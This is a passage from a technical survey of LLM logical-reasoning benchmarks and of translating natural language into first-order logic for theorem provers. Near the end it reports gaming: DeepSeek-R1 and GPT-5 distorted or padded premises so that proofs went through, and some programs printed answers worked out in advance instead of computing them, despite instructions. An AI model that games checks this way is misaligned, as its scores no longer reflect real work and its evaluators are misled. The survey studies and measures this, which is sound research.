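GPT-5.4 ranks second in this table with reasoning on and last with it off. The 37-point difference is far larger than the effect of any change of examples or wording in the earlier tests, so a score for GPT-5.4 means little unless the reasoning setting is given. Reasoning is also slower and more expensive. Gemini used about 12,500 tokens (words or pieces of words) per item, and GPT-5.4 used about 2,700 at high effort.

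### Why false hypotheses get the answer "unknown"

Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 made about 1,140 errors, and about 840 of them were false items that it labeled unknown. If it had labeled those correctly, its accuracy would have been close to 90%. This mistake was less common for Claude Sonnet 4.6 (30.0% of false items), Qwen3.5-27B (13.0%), and GPT-5.4 at high effort (5.7%).

*QMFOL* attributes this partly to a habit of reasoning forward from the premises toward the hypothesis. The student example from the section on generated items shows why that habit fails. In that example, every student has passed the exam. Students who have passed it and take the final course can graduate, and those who can graduate have a job offer or a place in a master's program.

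The true hypothesis is that every student who takes the final course has an offer or a place. The proof starts from its condition and ends at its conclusion. We pick any student who takes the course and apply the rules. She has passed the exam, so she can graduate, and therefore she has an offer or a place.

The false hypothesis is that some student takes the course and has neither an offer nor a place. If we look for a proof of this sentence, we find none, because no premise gives us such a student. A model that stops here has done the equivalent of one of the two prover runs, and "unknown" seems the natural answer. To reach "false", it has to suppose that there is such a student and look for a contradiction. She has passed the exam, so she can graduate, so she has an offer or a place, which contradicts the supposition.

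QMFOL builds each false hypothesis by negating a true one, so a disproof takes the same steps as the matching proof. Without reasoning, GPT-5.4 scores 77.1% on true items and 11.9% on false ones. The length of the argument can't explain this gap, so it must come from whether the model searches for the argument at all.

One printed item asks whether there is an animal that builds nests, has no stripes and has webbed feet. DeepSeek-V3.2 without reasoning worked out that no animal with webbed feet and no stripes can build nests, and correctly answered "false". GPT-5.4 at high effort noted that the premises don't establish that such an animal exists, but wrongly claimed that they don't rule one out, and answered "unknown". DeepSeek's answer had ten steps, so a model can still write out an argument with its reasoning mode off. This may be why DeepSeek did so much better than GPT-5.4 on false items.

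Another possible explanation is that models have trouble with existence claims rather than with disproof. A model may read "there exists an animal that …" as a question about whether the premises mention one. If all the false hypotheses claim that something exists, as the construction and the printed example suggest, QMFOL can't separate the two problems. Adding false hypotheses about a named individual would help separate them, and this would be easy because QMFOL's method allows for names.

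Models also err in the other direction, by labeling unknown items true or false. Claude Sonnet 4.6 called 14.4% of them false and 11.0% true, and DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning called 10.7% false and 6.0% true. *QMFOL* traces some of these errors to outside knowledge, as with the item about Mersenne numbers.

### Depth, width, distractors and topic

QMFOL varies one property at a time, so it can show what makes an item hard for a given model. From the simplest items (depth and width 5) to the most complex (depth and width 20), accuracy fell by about 9 points for Qwen3.5-27B and 13 for DeepSeek-V3.2 with reasoning. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 at high effort stayed roughly level. Gemini and Qwen3.5 wrote much more on the complex items, while GPT-5.4 wrote hardly any more.

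Distractors affect the models unequally, enough to change their order:

| Model | No distractors | 20 distractors |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99.7% | 98.8% |
| GPT-5.4, high effort | 98.1% | 96.4% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.2% | 87.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 92.4% | 89.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, no reasoning | 87.7% | 66.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 85.9% | 76.6% |
| GPT-5.4, no reasoning | 68.1% | 54.7% |

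Qwen3.5 scores five points higher than DeepSeek without distractors and two points lower with twenty distractors. A benchmark with a fixed number of distractors would have shown only one of these rankings.

Some answers changed from wrong to right when the program added distractors. GPT-5.4 at high effort missed the item about the nest-building animal but solved the version with five extra rules. *QMFOL* suggests that distractors can stimulate deeper thinking, but chance is a simpler explanation, since the test sampled one answer per item at a setting that makes answers vary from run to run. Asking each question several times would show which explanation is right.

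The effect of topic also depends on the model. GPT-5.4 at high effort scored between 96.8% and 98.2% on all four topics. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 84.7% on university life and 77.8% on animals. DeepSeek-V3.2 has a specific weakness in mathematics. It missed 16.8% of the mathematics items with reasoning, and 14.4% without, even though it solved items with the same logical structure in all three other topics.

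### Tests that no longer separate the strongest models

The simplest tests were the first to stop being useful. In Qi and colleagues' tests with a chain of thought, GPT-4o scored 100% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 99.2% on ProntoQA, a generated benchmark that needs only repeated modus ponens. Both also scored above 94% on ProverQA's easy items. The low scores on ProverQA's hard items come from models released in 2024, before long reasoning became standard, so they are weak evidence of what current models can do.

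FOLIO has a different limit because some of its labels are wrong. Even a model that reasons perfectly might score only about 92%, and a higher score would mean that it shares some of the annotators' mistakes. The best score in Qi and colleagues' tests was 83.6%, by Mistral Large, which may leave room for only about 8 points of improvement.

LLMEval, which publishes a logic benchmark in Chinese, gives two reasons why such tests become less useful over time. Models can memorize the templates behind generated items, and a test stops separating the strongest models once they can match a few answer keywords. LLMEval's annotators start from everyday situations instead, such as roommates planning a schedule. Memorized templates are a plausible worry for older benchmarks such as RuleTaker, but a less obvious explanation for results on QMFOL, which was new when the models were tested. The QMFOL items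 may simply be easy for the top two models, even at depth 20.

QMFOL still separates weaker models well, and its generator could produce deeper items, but the best models have little room left to improve on the current ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro made about 28 errors on 2,880 items, around 21 of them on items labeled "unknown". Mathematics had no more of the 28 errors than food or animals, with nine in each, and university life had one. A better model could gain at most those 28 items, and even a perfect reasoner would miss some of them if a few are faulty in the same way as the Mersenne item.

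## Having a model translate and a theorem prover decide

In the translation test, the model writes the formulas and a prover works out the label from them. If the item is sound and the prover finishes, a wrong label must come from a wrong formula.

Giving the deduction to a theorem prover changes which items are hard. When GPT-4 answered in English, it did much worse on FOLIO's template stories than on the stories people wrote from scratch. When it translated and a prover decided, it did better on the template stories, scoring 67.9% compared with 59.1% on the others. The template stories have longer arguments, which a prover handles easily, and their sentences are more uniform, with 33 different formula structures compared with 53 in the others.

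### LINC: ten translations and a vote

The LINC system, which Olausson and colleagues built in 2023, handles an item as follows:

1. The model reads eight solved examples, each a story with a formula under every sentence, and then the new story. It copies each new sentence and writes a formula under it.
2. It does this ten times, at a setting that makes its output vary.
3. Prover9 processes each of the ten translations separately. It returns a label, or an error message if it can't read the formulas.
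4. The program drops the translations with errors and takes the most common label. In a tie, the label that came up first wins.

The vote helps when mistakes are random, but it can't correct a mistake that the model makes consistently. About 13% of GPT-4's translations contained a syntax error, and if these errors occurred at random, all ten translations of an item would practically never fail. But on two FOLIO items all ten did, each time because GPT-4 had used the same symbol with different numbers of arguments.

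These are the results on the 182 FOLIO items that remained after Olausson and colleagues removed the faulty ones:

| Model | Best method without a prover | LINC |
|---|---|---|
| StarCoder+ | 41.8% | 56.0% |
| GPT-3.5 | 54.9% | 62.6% |
| GPT-4 | 75.3% | 72.5% |

GPT-4's small loss may be due to chance. The prover helped much more on ProofWriter, whose short template sentences are easy to translate. GPT-3.5 reached 96.4% there and GPT-4 reached 98.3%, 26 points above GPT-4's chain-of-thought score. GPT-3.5 reasoning by itself was no better than chance once a proof needed two steps, but with LINC it was nearly perfect at every depth up to five.

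Olausson and colleagues also had the models write the formulas and then choose the label themselves. This generally worked no better than asking for the label directly, so the gain came from the prover rather than from writing the formulas.

### Logic-LM: repairing formulas from error messages

*Logic-LM* (Pan, Albalak and colleagues, 2023) tries to repair unreadable formulas instead of relying on a majority vote to override them. The model first lists its predicates with their meanings, such as "x downloads y" for Download(x, y), and then writes one set of formulas. If Prover9 reports an error, the model receives the faulty formulas, the error message and examples of common errors with their corrections, and tries again until the formulas run or it reaches a limit. If they never run, the system answers using a chain of thought.

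With GPT-4 and no repairs, Logic-LM scored 78.9% on 204 FOLIO items, compared with 70.6% for chain of thought alone. The published percentages imply that the formulas ran for 163 items and gave the right label for 131 of them. Chain of thought handled the remaining 41 items and got 30 right. The translations therefore produced the right label for 64% of all items, well below the overall score.

Repair made the formulas run for another 12 items, and about 9 of these got the right label. The chain of thought they replaced had about the same success rate (30 of 41), so repair gained almost nothing here. Pan and colleagues explain that an error message helps the model make an invalid formula valid, but a valid formula can still misrepresent the sentence.

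FOLIO reports that GPT-4 scores 73.1% on its test set with LINC and 78.1% with Logic-LM, compared with 68.9% with chain of thought. These scores are now mainly of historical interest. They also don't show which system translates better, because some of Logic-LM's answers may not come from a translation.

### One property with two names

A translation can fail even if every formula in it looks right. GPT-3.5 produced these formulas for a short story about squares:

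| | Sentence | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| Premise 1 | All squares have four sides. | ∀x (Square(x) → FourSides(x)) |
| Premise 2 | All four-sided things are shapes. | ∀x (FourSided(x) → Shape(x)) |
| Hypothesis | All squares are shapes. | ∀x (Square(x) → Shape(x)) |

A theorem prover treats FourSides and FourSided as unrelated properties, even though a reader can see that they are the same. FOLIO's own formulas contain a similar mismatch between IsChessPlayer and IsChestPlayer.

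To test whether the hypothesis follows, Prover9 assumes that it is false, meaning that some object c is a square but not a shape. Premise 1 then gives FourSides(c), and Premise 2 gives ¬FourSided(c), because c would otherwise be a shape. These two results would contradict each other, and the label would be true, if the property had the same name in both premises. Because the names differ, there is no contradiction and nothing more to derive.

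The second run adds the hypothesis itself and also finds no contradiction, since all three formulas hold in a world whose only inhabitant has none of these properties. Prover9 therefore returns "unknown", which is correct for the formulas but wrong for the story. Because the formulas are syntactically valid, Prover9 gives no error message, and a repair procedure like Logic-LM's would never start.

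GPT-4 translated this story correctly but made a similar mistake in another one, where it used both NotLiveAtHome and ¬LiveAtHome.

The survey *Natural Language to First-Order Logic LLM-based Autoformalization* (Brunello, Curaba and colleagues, 2026) separates choosing a vocabulary from translating into it. "Every student passed some exam" can be translated with a relation between students and exams, Passed(x, y), or a single property of students, PassedSomeExam(x). Either is acceptable for the sentence on its own, but if another premise concerns a particular exam, only the relation lets the prover connect the two premises. The survey concludes that the leading reasoning models translate well when they are given the vocabulary, which suggests that much of the remaining difficulty lies in choosing it.

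Having the model choose its predicates in a separate step has helped only a little. In *Improving Symbolic Translation of Language Models for Logical Reasoning*, Thatikonda, Han and colleagues (2026) trained four small models to translate, then had them list the predicates before writing the formulas. On FOLIO, this raised the accuracy of Gemma-3-4B from 37.0% to 40.9%. Of the other three models, one lost two points and two gained little or nothing.

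### Other ways a translation fails

The wrong label that results depends on whether the translation loses information or adds it.

| Failure | Example | Likely effect |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax error | "Summer" is a property in one formula and a name in another | no label |
| Missing implicit information | no formula states that Harry is a person | "unknown" instead of "true" or "false" |
| Several facts in one predicate | NaziGermanPolitician(heinrich) | "unknown" instead of "true" or "false" |
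| "Some" translated as "every" | one member's vote becomes every member's vote | "true" or "false" instead of "unknown" |
| "Or" read as exclusive | someone who studies can't also teach | "true" or "false" instead of "unknown" |

Syntax errors are the easiest to detect. Thatikonda and colleagues list symbols with inconsistent numbers of arguments, variables without a quantifier, unbalanced parentheses and characters that the prover doesn't accept, such as the decimal point in "42.3 billion". Prover9 reports these errors, but it can't detect when a well-formed formula has the wrong meaning.

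The example about Harry comes from a FOLIO story in which a person who reads a book gains knowledge. GPT-4 translated this as a rule with three conditions: x is a person, y is a book, and x reads y. It translated "Harry read the book 'Walden'" as Reads(harry, walden), which satisfies only the third condition. The sentence says that *Walden* is a book, and any reader assumes that Harry is a person, but without formulas for both facts the prover can't apply the rule.

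*Quizzing the Translation* (Suo and Emami, 2026) points out that swapping "every" for "some" corrupts all the inferences that follow. The resulting error depends on the direction of the swap. Suppose Ann is a member of a club. If "every member votes" becomes "some member votes", the prover can no longer prove that Ann votes, and a true hypothesis gets the label "unknown". If "some member votes" becomes "every member votes", the prover proves that Ann votes even though the story leaves this open.

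"Or" can cause the same two kinds of error. If everyone studies or teaches, and Ben studies, then "Ben teaches" is unknown, but a formula that rules out doing both makes it false. Olausson and colleagues put several "either … or" sentences in their examples, but the models still translated them inconsistently. GPT-3.5 turned "A man is either kind or evil" into a formula that means "x is a kind man, or x is evil and not a man". FOLIO's reference formulas are inconsistent too. The one for "a person either studies or teaches" allows both, although the annotators were supposed to treat "either … or" as exactly one.

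*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks the meaning of a formula before the prover uses it. A grammar produces possible readings of the English sentence without a language model, and a solver tests whether the model's formula is equivalent to one of them. If the check is inconclusive, the system abstains instead of rejecting the formula. Most of the test benchmarks, including ProofWriter and RuleTaker, use simple generated English. A grammar would probably have more trouble with FOLIO's sentences.

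### How chain of thought fails on the same items

GPT-4's mistakes with LINC mostly lost information, so the prover answered "unknown" too often. Olausson and colleagues compared this with GPT-4's chain of thought on FOLIO:

| | Chain of thought | LINC |
|---|---|---|
| Share of answers that were "unknown" | 41% | 57% |
| Precision of "true" and "false" answers | 81% | 93% |
| Recall on true and false items | 75% | 60% |

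When LINC answered "true" or "false", it was usually right, but it missed many items where one of these was the correct label. The figures imply that LINC got about 94% of the items labeled "unknown" right, compared with about 76% for the chain of thought. Some of LINC's correct answers on these items may be accidental, because a translation that has lost a premise also leads to "unknown".

Chain of thought failed in other ways. Sometimes the answer didn't match the reasoning. In one story, GPT-4 found no evidence that platypuses are reptiles, but answered "false" instead of "unknown". In other cases it made an invalid inference. One story says that international students with an F1 visa must apply for a CPT or OPT permit if they want to work in the US. It also says that Mike, an international student, must apply for CPT if he wants to work. GPT-4 concluded that Mike has an F1 visa, but students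 with another visa might need CPT too.

GPT-4 also failed to find arguments that start from the hypothesis. One story has these premises, slightly reworded:

- Anything that can transport multiple passengers is not empty.
- All airlines can transport multiple passengers.
- All planes are empty, and all Boeing 707s are planes.
- If Greyhound is not an airline, there are no Greyhound planes.

The hypothesis that a Greyhound is a Boeing 707 is labeled false. To see why, suppose it is true. Then a Greyhound is a plane, so it is empty and can't transport multiple passengers, which means it is not an airline. But then there are no Greyhound planes, which contradicts the supposition. A prover's second run always begins by supposing the hypothesis, but none of GPT-4's ten chains of thought did.

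Because the methods fail in different ways, they often fail on different items. Only LINC failed on 29 items, only chain of thought failed on 24, and both failed on 21, most of which were ambiguous or faulty. A system that always picked the better method for each item would have scored 88% (161 of 182).

### Results from 2026

*NL2Logic* (Putra, Basuki and colleagues, 2026) eliminated nearly all syntax errors, but its translations of FOLIO were still not good. A language model splits each sentence at its outermost connective or quantifier, then splits the parts in the same way until only simple statements remain. Ordinary code assembles the formula from these parts, so the model can't misplace a parenthesis.

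They tested this method inside Logic-LM with 13 open models of up to 27 billion parameters. About 99% of the formulas ran, but accuracy on the FOLIO items that ran was only 26% to 41%. Always answering "true" would score 38.5% on FOLIO's test set. On ProofWriter, accuracy ranged from 37% to 91%.

A method can produce valid formulas more often and still be less accurate. Using Gemma-2-27B, Putra and colleagues compared their method, NL2Logic, with one that only restricts the model's output to grammatical formulas. On FOLIO, NL2Logic produced valid syntax more often (99% compared with 81%) but was less accurate (40% compared with 61%).

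One likely reason is that NL2Logic translates each sentence separately. In an example from Putra and colleagues, the premise that John is Alice's father and the hypothesis that he is her parent end up with unrelated predicates. The system also sometimes analyzes "John is unable to walk" as the negation of "John is not unable to walk", then splits that sentence in turn, and never finishes. The paper even prints an incorrect formula as an example of a finished translation. The original sentence says that Rina is either a student who is unaware that caffeine is a drug or a non-student who is aware of it, but in the formula the student is aware and the non-student is unaware.

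Ni and colleagues got much better results with a stronger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, on their refined version of FOLIO's validation set. They gave the model no examples and had it write a Python program that passed the formulas to the solver Z3. If the program failed, the model had up to three attempts to repair it.

| Correct label | Items | Chain of thought | Translation and Z3 |
|---|---|---|---|
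| True | 73 | 89.0% | 90.4% |
| False | 61 | 44.3% | 77.0% |
| Unknown | 69 | 84.1% | 91.3% |
| All | 203 | 73.9% | 86.7% |

Of the 26 additional correct answers, 20 are on false items. This fits the QMFOL results, where several models seemed not to look for disproofs. Z3 tests for a disproof on every item. The solver's advantage may be smaller with newer models, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 99.3% on QMFOL's false items without one.

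### Whether the model only translates

The pipeline separates translation from deduction only if the model doesn't work out the answer while it translates. This was a safe assumption for GPT-3.5 on ProofWriter. Without the prover, it scored at chance on longer proofs, so it could not have reached 96.4% with the prover by working out the answers itself. The assumption is less safe for reasoning models, which write at length before they produce any formulas and can solve many of these items without a prover.

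In *Solver-Like Behavior in Large Language Models as Formalizers*, Amonkar, Mohan and colleagues (November 2026) examined what language models write before they formalize a problem. They used 100 problems from each of four benchmarks: scheduling a meeting, planning a day of meetings in different places, logic grid puzzles, and rearranging blocks. Three open models (DeepSeek-V4-Flash, GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3.8-27B) had to write a program that finds the solution. Some programs stated the constraints for a solver such as Z3, while others searched for the solution in Python. They prompted the models not to solve the problem in their reasoning.

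A passage counts as *solver-like* if it assigns, tests or rules out values for the unknowns in the problem. Suppose Ann, Bob and Cy must sit in chairs 1 to 3, with Ann to the left of Bob and Cy not in chair 1. Writing that Ann's chair number is smaller than Bob's is translation, while working out that Ann must take chair 1 because neither Bob nor Cy can is solver-like. Another language model, Gemma 4 31B, classified every paragraph. In a check of 110 paragraphs, it agreed with a human annotator on 103.

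Of the 2,000 reasoning texts, 85% contained solver-like passages, which took up 24% of all reasoning tokens. In 77% of the texts, these passages reached a complete answer. Most of the programs then computed the answer again from scratch. Only 163 of the 1,791 programs that ran (9%) took something from the answer in the reasoning:

- 47 printed the answer without computing it.
- 88 had part of the answer written into them.
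- 28 did search, but in an order chosen to arrive at that answer.

A test that checks only the output can't distinguish a program that prints a correct answer from one that computes it. But when the reasoning was wrong, none of the 19 programs that printed its answer were correct, while 32% of the 84 that computed their own were. Another 37 of those 84 produced the same wrong answer as the reasoning, perhaps because both relied on the same misreading of the problem.

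The study also contains evidence that solving in advance doesn't inflate the scores much. Models that did more solving in advance on a given problem were not noticeably more accurate. For the two kinds of meeting problem, Amonkar and colleagues also replaced names, times and places with placeholders and supplied the real values only when the program ran. This reduced the number of solver-like tokens by 97% without lowering accuracy. Warnings in the prompt reduced solver-like behavior by only about a quarter.

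None of these tasks involves deciding whether premises entail a hypothesis, so the percentages may be different for FOLIO or ProofWriter. A model that hands over only formulas, as in LINC, can't print a label. But it has the hypothesis in its input while it translates, so an answer it has already worked out can influence the formulas. If it has concluded that all squares are shapes, it may use one name for "four-sided" because the proof needs it. It may add Person(harry) because the argument doesn't work without it. Both changes improve the translation, but they rely on deduction, so the score no longer measures translation alone. A model could also adjust its formulas to fit a wrong conclusion. Ni and colleagues' agent has more freedom, since it writes a whole Python program and its score depends only on the label.

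One way to prevent this is to have the model translate each sentence without seeing the others, as NL2Logic does. The model then can't work out the label, but it also can't keep its predicates consistent across sentences. Giving it a fixed list of predicates would solve that problem, but the test would no longer measure whether the model can choose a suitable vocabulary.

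## Scoring the translation itself

A theorem prover returns a label even if the formulas misstate the story, so researchers need to score the model's translation separately. The available scoring methods often give conflicting results for the same formula.

### Valid formulas and matching labels

The weakest measure is *syntactic validity*, which checks only whether a program can parse the formulas. A formula that means "no cat is an animal" would pass as a translation of "all cats are animals". In 2023 tests on FOLIO, Han, Schoelkopf and colleagues counted an item as valid if all its formulas parsed, and about 93% of GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's translations passed.

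Execution accuracy is stricter, because the formulas must also lead a prover to the right label. Without worked examples, GPT-4 scored 51.7% and GPT-3.5 scored 50.4%, so about four items in ten had formulas that parsed but gave the wrong label. A useless translation that gave every formula its own unrelated predicates would still score 27%, because the prover would always return "unknown", which is the correct label for 61 of the 226 test items.

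Execution accuracy can be too harsh. As Brunello, Geatti and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Struggle at NL-FOL Translation?*, point out, a story with one mistranslated sentence can get the same score as a story with nothing but mistranslated sentences. It can also be too lenient. Suppose a story says that all cats are animals, Tom is a cat, and Rex is an animal. A model translates the first sentence as

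∀x (Cat(x) ↔ Animal(x)),

where ↔ means "if and only if". The formula wrongly adds that all animals are cats.

| Hypothesis | Label with → (correct) | Label with ↔ (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Tom is an animal. | True | True |
| Tom is not an animal. | False | False |
| Rex is a cat. | Unknown | True |

Only the hypothesis about Rex exposes the mistake. The wrong formula entails the correct one, so only "unknown" items can reveal the error, unless the formula makes the premises contradictory. If a premise is too weak, some proofs may no longer go through, which can only show up on true and false items. Whether execution accuracy detects an error therefore depends on which hypotheses come with the story.

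### Accepting a translation because its label matches

A matching label is therefore weak evidence that any single translation is correct, yet several projects use it as a filter. The training set PROOFFOL, described in the survey by Brunello and colleagues, contains only those GPT-4o translations of ProofWriter items for which a prover returned the original label. If the cat story came with only the hypothesis about Tom, the ↔ formula would pass this filter, and a model trained on it would learn the mistake as correct. The round-trip filter for QMFOL and the repair loop for FOLIO have the same weakness. Such filters still remove many bad translations, and would remove more if each story had several hypotheses that depend on different premises, as the survey suggests.

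In *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026) tested whether models exploit this weakness by adjusting their formulas until a proof works. They gave GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 203 items from FOLIO and 100 from another benchmark, Multi-LogiEval. The models had to translate each item into Lean and prove or disprove the hypothesis.

One FOLIO story says that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo. The hypothesis is that it won the most medals in the last Summer Olympics. To connect the two, the translation needs a rule that links winning in a place to winning the event held there. DeepSeek-R1 mistranslated the premise as a statement about the last Olympics, which made it identical to the hypothesis. The proof was therefore trivial, and the label, "true", was correct. GPT-5 kept the place and the event separate and found no proof. It then added the hypothesis itself as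 a premise but still answered "uncertain", which the label score counted as wrong.

When the models wrote the translation and the proof together, Kim and colleagues found no systematic pattern of this kind. In one test, which needs no reference formula, they asked for a proof of each hypothesis and, in a separate run, for a disproof. Consistent premises can't support both, so if both runs succeed, at least one translation is wrong or the item is faulty. On FOLIO, both succeeded for 7 to 11 items, depending on the model and prompt. Eight of the items were faulty, mostly because their premises were contradictory, and without them 0 to 4 cases remained. But the test can't detect a translation that is wrong in the same way in both runs, and the language model that judged the translations missed the error in the medal story. Wrong translations with correct labels may therefore be more common than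 the study found.

### Equivalence to a reference formula

The strictest measure is whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to the reference formula. A solver such as Z3 assumes that one formula is true and the other false, then searches for a contradiction. If it finds one, the formulas agree in every situation. The ↔ formula fails this test because, in a world with a dog in it, the correct formula is true and the ↔ formula is false.

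The test requires both formulas to use the same predicates. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues give the example "Every country located in EU is an EU country". The reference formula uses two predicates for the condition, Country(x) ∧ InEU(x), while a model might write CountryInEU(x). Both are reasonable translations, but a solver treats their predicates as unrelated. Some programs match predicates by spelling, which is unreliable because LikesCats and LikesCars differ by one letter but mean different things, while Car and Automobile mean the same thing but are spelled very differently.

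Even when the predicates match, the equivalence test rejects many correct translations. Suo and Emami audited 434 translations of FOLIO premises by GPT-4.1 and the small model Qwen2.5-7B, with an expert checking every suspected error. In 185 of these translations, the predicates were compatible with the reference. Their figures imply that the test rejected all ten wrong translations in this group, but also about 40% of the correct ones. Faulty reference formulas and ambiguous sentences probably explain some of these mistaken rejections. The test also gives no partial credit, so a formula that omits one adjective gets the same score as one that is entirely wrong.

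The *LE score* (for "logical equivalence"), introduced with MALLS, is a graded alternative. It pairs up the predicates of the two formulas, drops the quantifiers, and lists every combination of true and false for the predicates. The score is the share of combinations on which the formulas agree. The sentence about the EU has three predicates and so eight combinations. The formulas disagree on one, so a correct translation gets 7/8, or 0.875. They disagree because InEU is paired with CountryInEU, which makes anything in the EU count as a country, including Paris. But a translation that keeps the reference's predicates and wrongly replaces "for all" with "there exists" gets a perfect 1, because the score ignores quantifiers.

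### Scores for resemblance

Other measures reward formulas for looking like the reference. BLEU, which comes from machine translation, counts short sequences of symbols that the two formulas share. BERTScore compares numerical representations of the text from a language model, and Smatch++ compares the formulas as graphs. Thatikonda, Buntine and Shareghi (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivity and Alignment of FOL Closeness Metrics*, changed FOLIO's reference formulas in controlled ways and scored the results against the originals:

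| Change | BLEU | BERTScore | Smatch++ | LE score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "for all" and "there exists" | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
| Add or remove negations | 0.68 | 0.96 | 0.38 | 0.77 |
| Replace predicate names with letters | 0.25 | 0.90 | 0.69 | 0.97 |

The first change usually alters the meaning completely, but every score stays high because only a symbol or two changes. The third change leaves the logical structure intact, but BLEU falls to 0.25. Only about 61% of the FOLIO formulas had a quantifier to swap, but that doesn't explain the high scores in the first row, because the scores were also between 0.94 and 0.99 on MALLS, where nearly all formulas have one.

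Thatikonda and colleagues recommend BERTScore, alone or combined with other measures, because its ranking of GPT-4o's translations was closest to that of a language model acting as judge. It may therefore be useful for ranking typical outputs, but it can't show that a translation is correct, since it gives 0.99 to a translation with a swapped quantifier.

In *FOLBench*, Siddiqi (2026) tries to make graph comparison more sensitive to logic by separately scoring features such as quantifier scope and the arguments of predicates. The argument score is meant to catch reversals such as Parent(Bob, Alice) for Parent(Alice, Bob). But the published formula only counts how many arguments the two predicates share. Here they share both, so the formula, read literally, gives the reversed version full marks.

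### Quizzing a translation

Suo and Emami score a translation by what follows from it. Their metric, called SIV, derives two sets of test statements from the reference formula and uses Vampire to check which of them the translation entails. Take their example "Every car has a black, round wheel", with the reference formula

∀x (Car(x) → ∃y (Wheel(y) ∧ HasWheel(x, y) ∧ Black(y) ∧ Round(y))).

*Positive* statements follow from the reference, so a correct translation must entail them. There are five here, including the reference itself and "if there is a car, there is a black wheel". *Contrastive* statements are stronger than the reference or incompatible with it, so a correct translation must not entail them. For example, "everything has a black, round wheel" is stronger because the reference covers only cars. The program makes contrastive statements with ten types of edit, such as swapping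 a quantifier or dropping a condition, and keeps only those that Vampire confirms are stronger or incompatible.

The score is an F1 score:

SIV = 2p / (p + P + c),

where P is the number of positive statements, p is how many of them the translation entails, and c is the number of contrastive statements it wrongly entails. A translation that leaves out "black" fails two of the five positive statements and entails no contrastive ones, so it gets 6/8, or 0.75. The failed statements both mention blackness, which shows where the mistake is.

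To compare SIV with other measures, Suo and Emami made 372 variants of FOLIO formulas and used Vampire to confirm how each was related to its original. These are the average scores:

| Variant | SIV | BLEU | BERTScore | Smatch++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, in different notation | 1.00 | 0.49 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Too strong | 0.93 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.81 |
| Too weak, with a part missing | 0.44 | 0.32 | 0.73 | 0.63 |
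| Too weak, with the main structure broken | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.82 | 0.74 |

The three older measures all score the last group above the one before it, because swapping a quantifier preserves more symbols than deleting a part. Among the wrong variants, severity explains 80% of the variation in SIV and at most 17% in any other graded measure. These percentages depend on Suo and Emami's decision to treat the two middle groups as equally severe, although SIV scores them very differently. SIV's advantage remained when they merged those groups, with figures of 71% and at most 7%.

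The 0.93 for overly strong formulas is harder to defend if a prover is going to use them, because an overly strong premise can prove things that the story doesn't support. In the audit of real translations, SIV gave a perfect 1.0 to one that had turned "if" into "if and only if", the same mistake as in the cat example. SIV can detect an overstatement only if one of its edits produces a statement that exposes it, and none of the ten edits did. An eleventh edit lowered the score to 0.889.

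On the audited translations with compatible predicates, SIV was slightly better than Smatch++ at distinguishing correct translations from wrong ones, but with only ten wrong translations the difference could be due to chance. SIV's average score was 0.80 for correct translations and only 0.20 for major errors, whereas BERTScore's averages were 0.89 and 0.82. When the models chose their own predicates, over 70% of the translations used different ones from the reference. SIV flags a translation if it can't match its predicates to the reference's. Correct translations with different predicates averaged only 0.29, so anyone who ignores the flag will mistake different predicates for an error.

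### Comparing a translation with the readings of a grammar

FOL-Proof, from Clark and Katz, doesn't need a reference formula. It works out the possible readings of the sentence with the English Resource Grammar, a large grammar written by hand. "Every student saw a teacher" has two:

∀x (Student(x) → ∃y (Teacher(y) ∧ Saw(x, y)))

∃y (Teacher(y) ∧ ∀x (Student(x) → Saw(x, y)))

In the first, the students may have seen different teachers, while in the second they all saw the same one. A test with a single reference formula would mark one of these wrong, but FOL-Proof accepts both. It rejects a translation only after a complete search has ruled out every reading it can express in logic.

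Clark and Katz built a test of 2,000 long sentences paired with formulas, half of which contained one deliberate error. FOL-Proof judged every formula correctly. The best language model judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 98.8% of the correct formulas but also half of the wrong ones. On ProofWriter's own reference formulas, FOL-Proof accepted 77.8% and abstained on the rest. FOL-Proof needs a set of conventions for each benchmark, because "the cat" is a name in RuleTaker but a category in PrOntoQA.

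On translations by three small language models, FOL-Proof agreed with the reference formulas at least 99.7% of the time. On two of the four benchmarks, it accepted 52 translations that were wrong according to the references. Clark and Katz attribute these to ambiguity and note that the accuracy would be 100% if these translations were counted as correct. That is fair for sentences like "some student saw every teacher", which have two readings. But others have the form "some A is not B", which the grammar also allows to mean "it is not the case that some A is B". Hardly anyone would say "some student is not tired" to mean that no student is tired.

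FOL-Proof can also filter translations before they go to a prover. When Clark and Katz answered a question only if FOL-Proof had accepted every formula in its translation, all the answers were correct on three benchmarks. But they could answer only 25.5% of the ProofWriter questions, 70.2% of RuleTaker and 56.7% of PrOntoQA this way. Without the filter, using the first translation that ran gave correct answers to 76.5% of the ProofWriter questions, but about 15% of the answers it gave were wrong. The filter suits uses where a wrong answer is much worse than no answer.

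### When the test lowers the score

Scores like GPT-4's 51.7% on FOLIO, which seemed to show that language models translate poorly, mix choosing the predicates with writing the formula. Brunello, Geatti and colleagues therefore tested formula writing separately. The model gets one sentence and a list of predicates and names with their meanings, but no worked examples. Z3 then checks whether the model's formula is equivalent to the reference. The test used 159 sentences from logic textbook exercises and 1,565 premises from FOLIO's training set.

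| Model | Textbook sentences | FOLIO premises |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 94% | 80% |
| Qwen3-30B | 85% | 74% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 84% | 73% |
| Qwen3-8B | 84% | 72% |

These scores aren't directly comparable with GPT-4's, because the models are newer and the test grades single sentences instead of whole stories. A model can be good at translating sentences and still mistranslate something in most stories. A FOLIO item has about six formulas, so a model that gets each one right 80% of the time gets all six right only 26% of the time, if its errors are independent.

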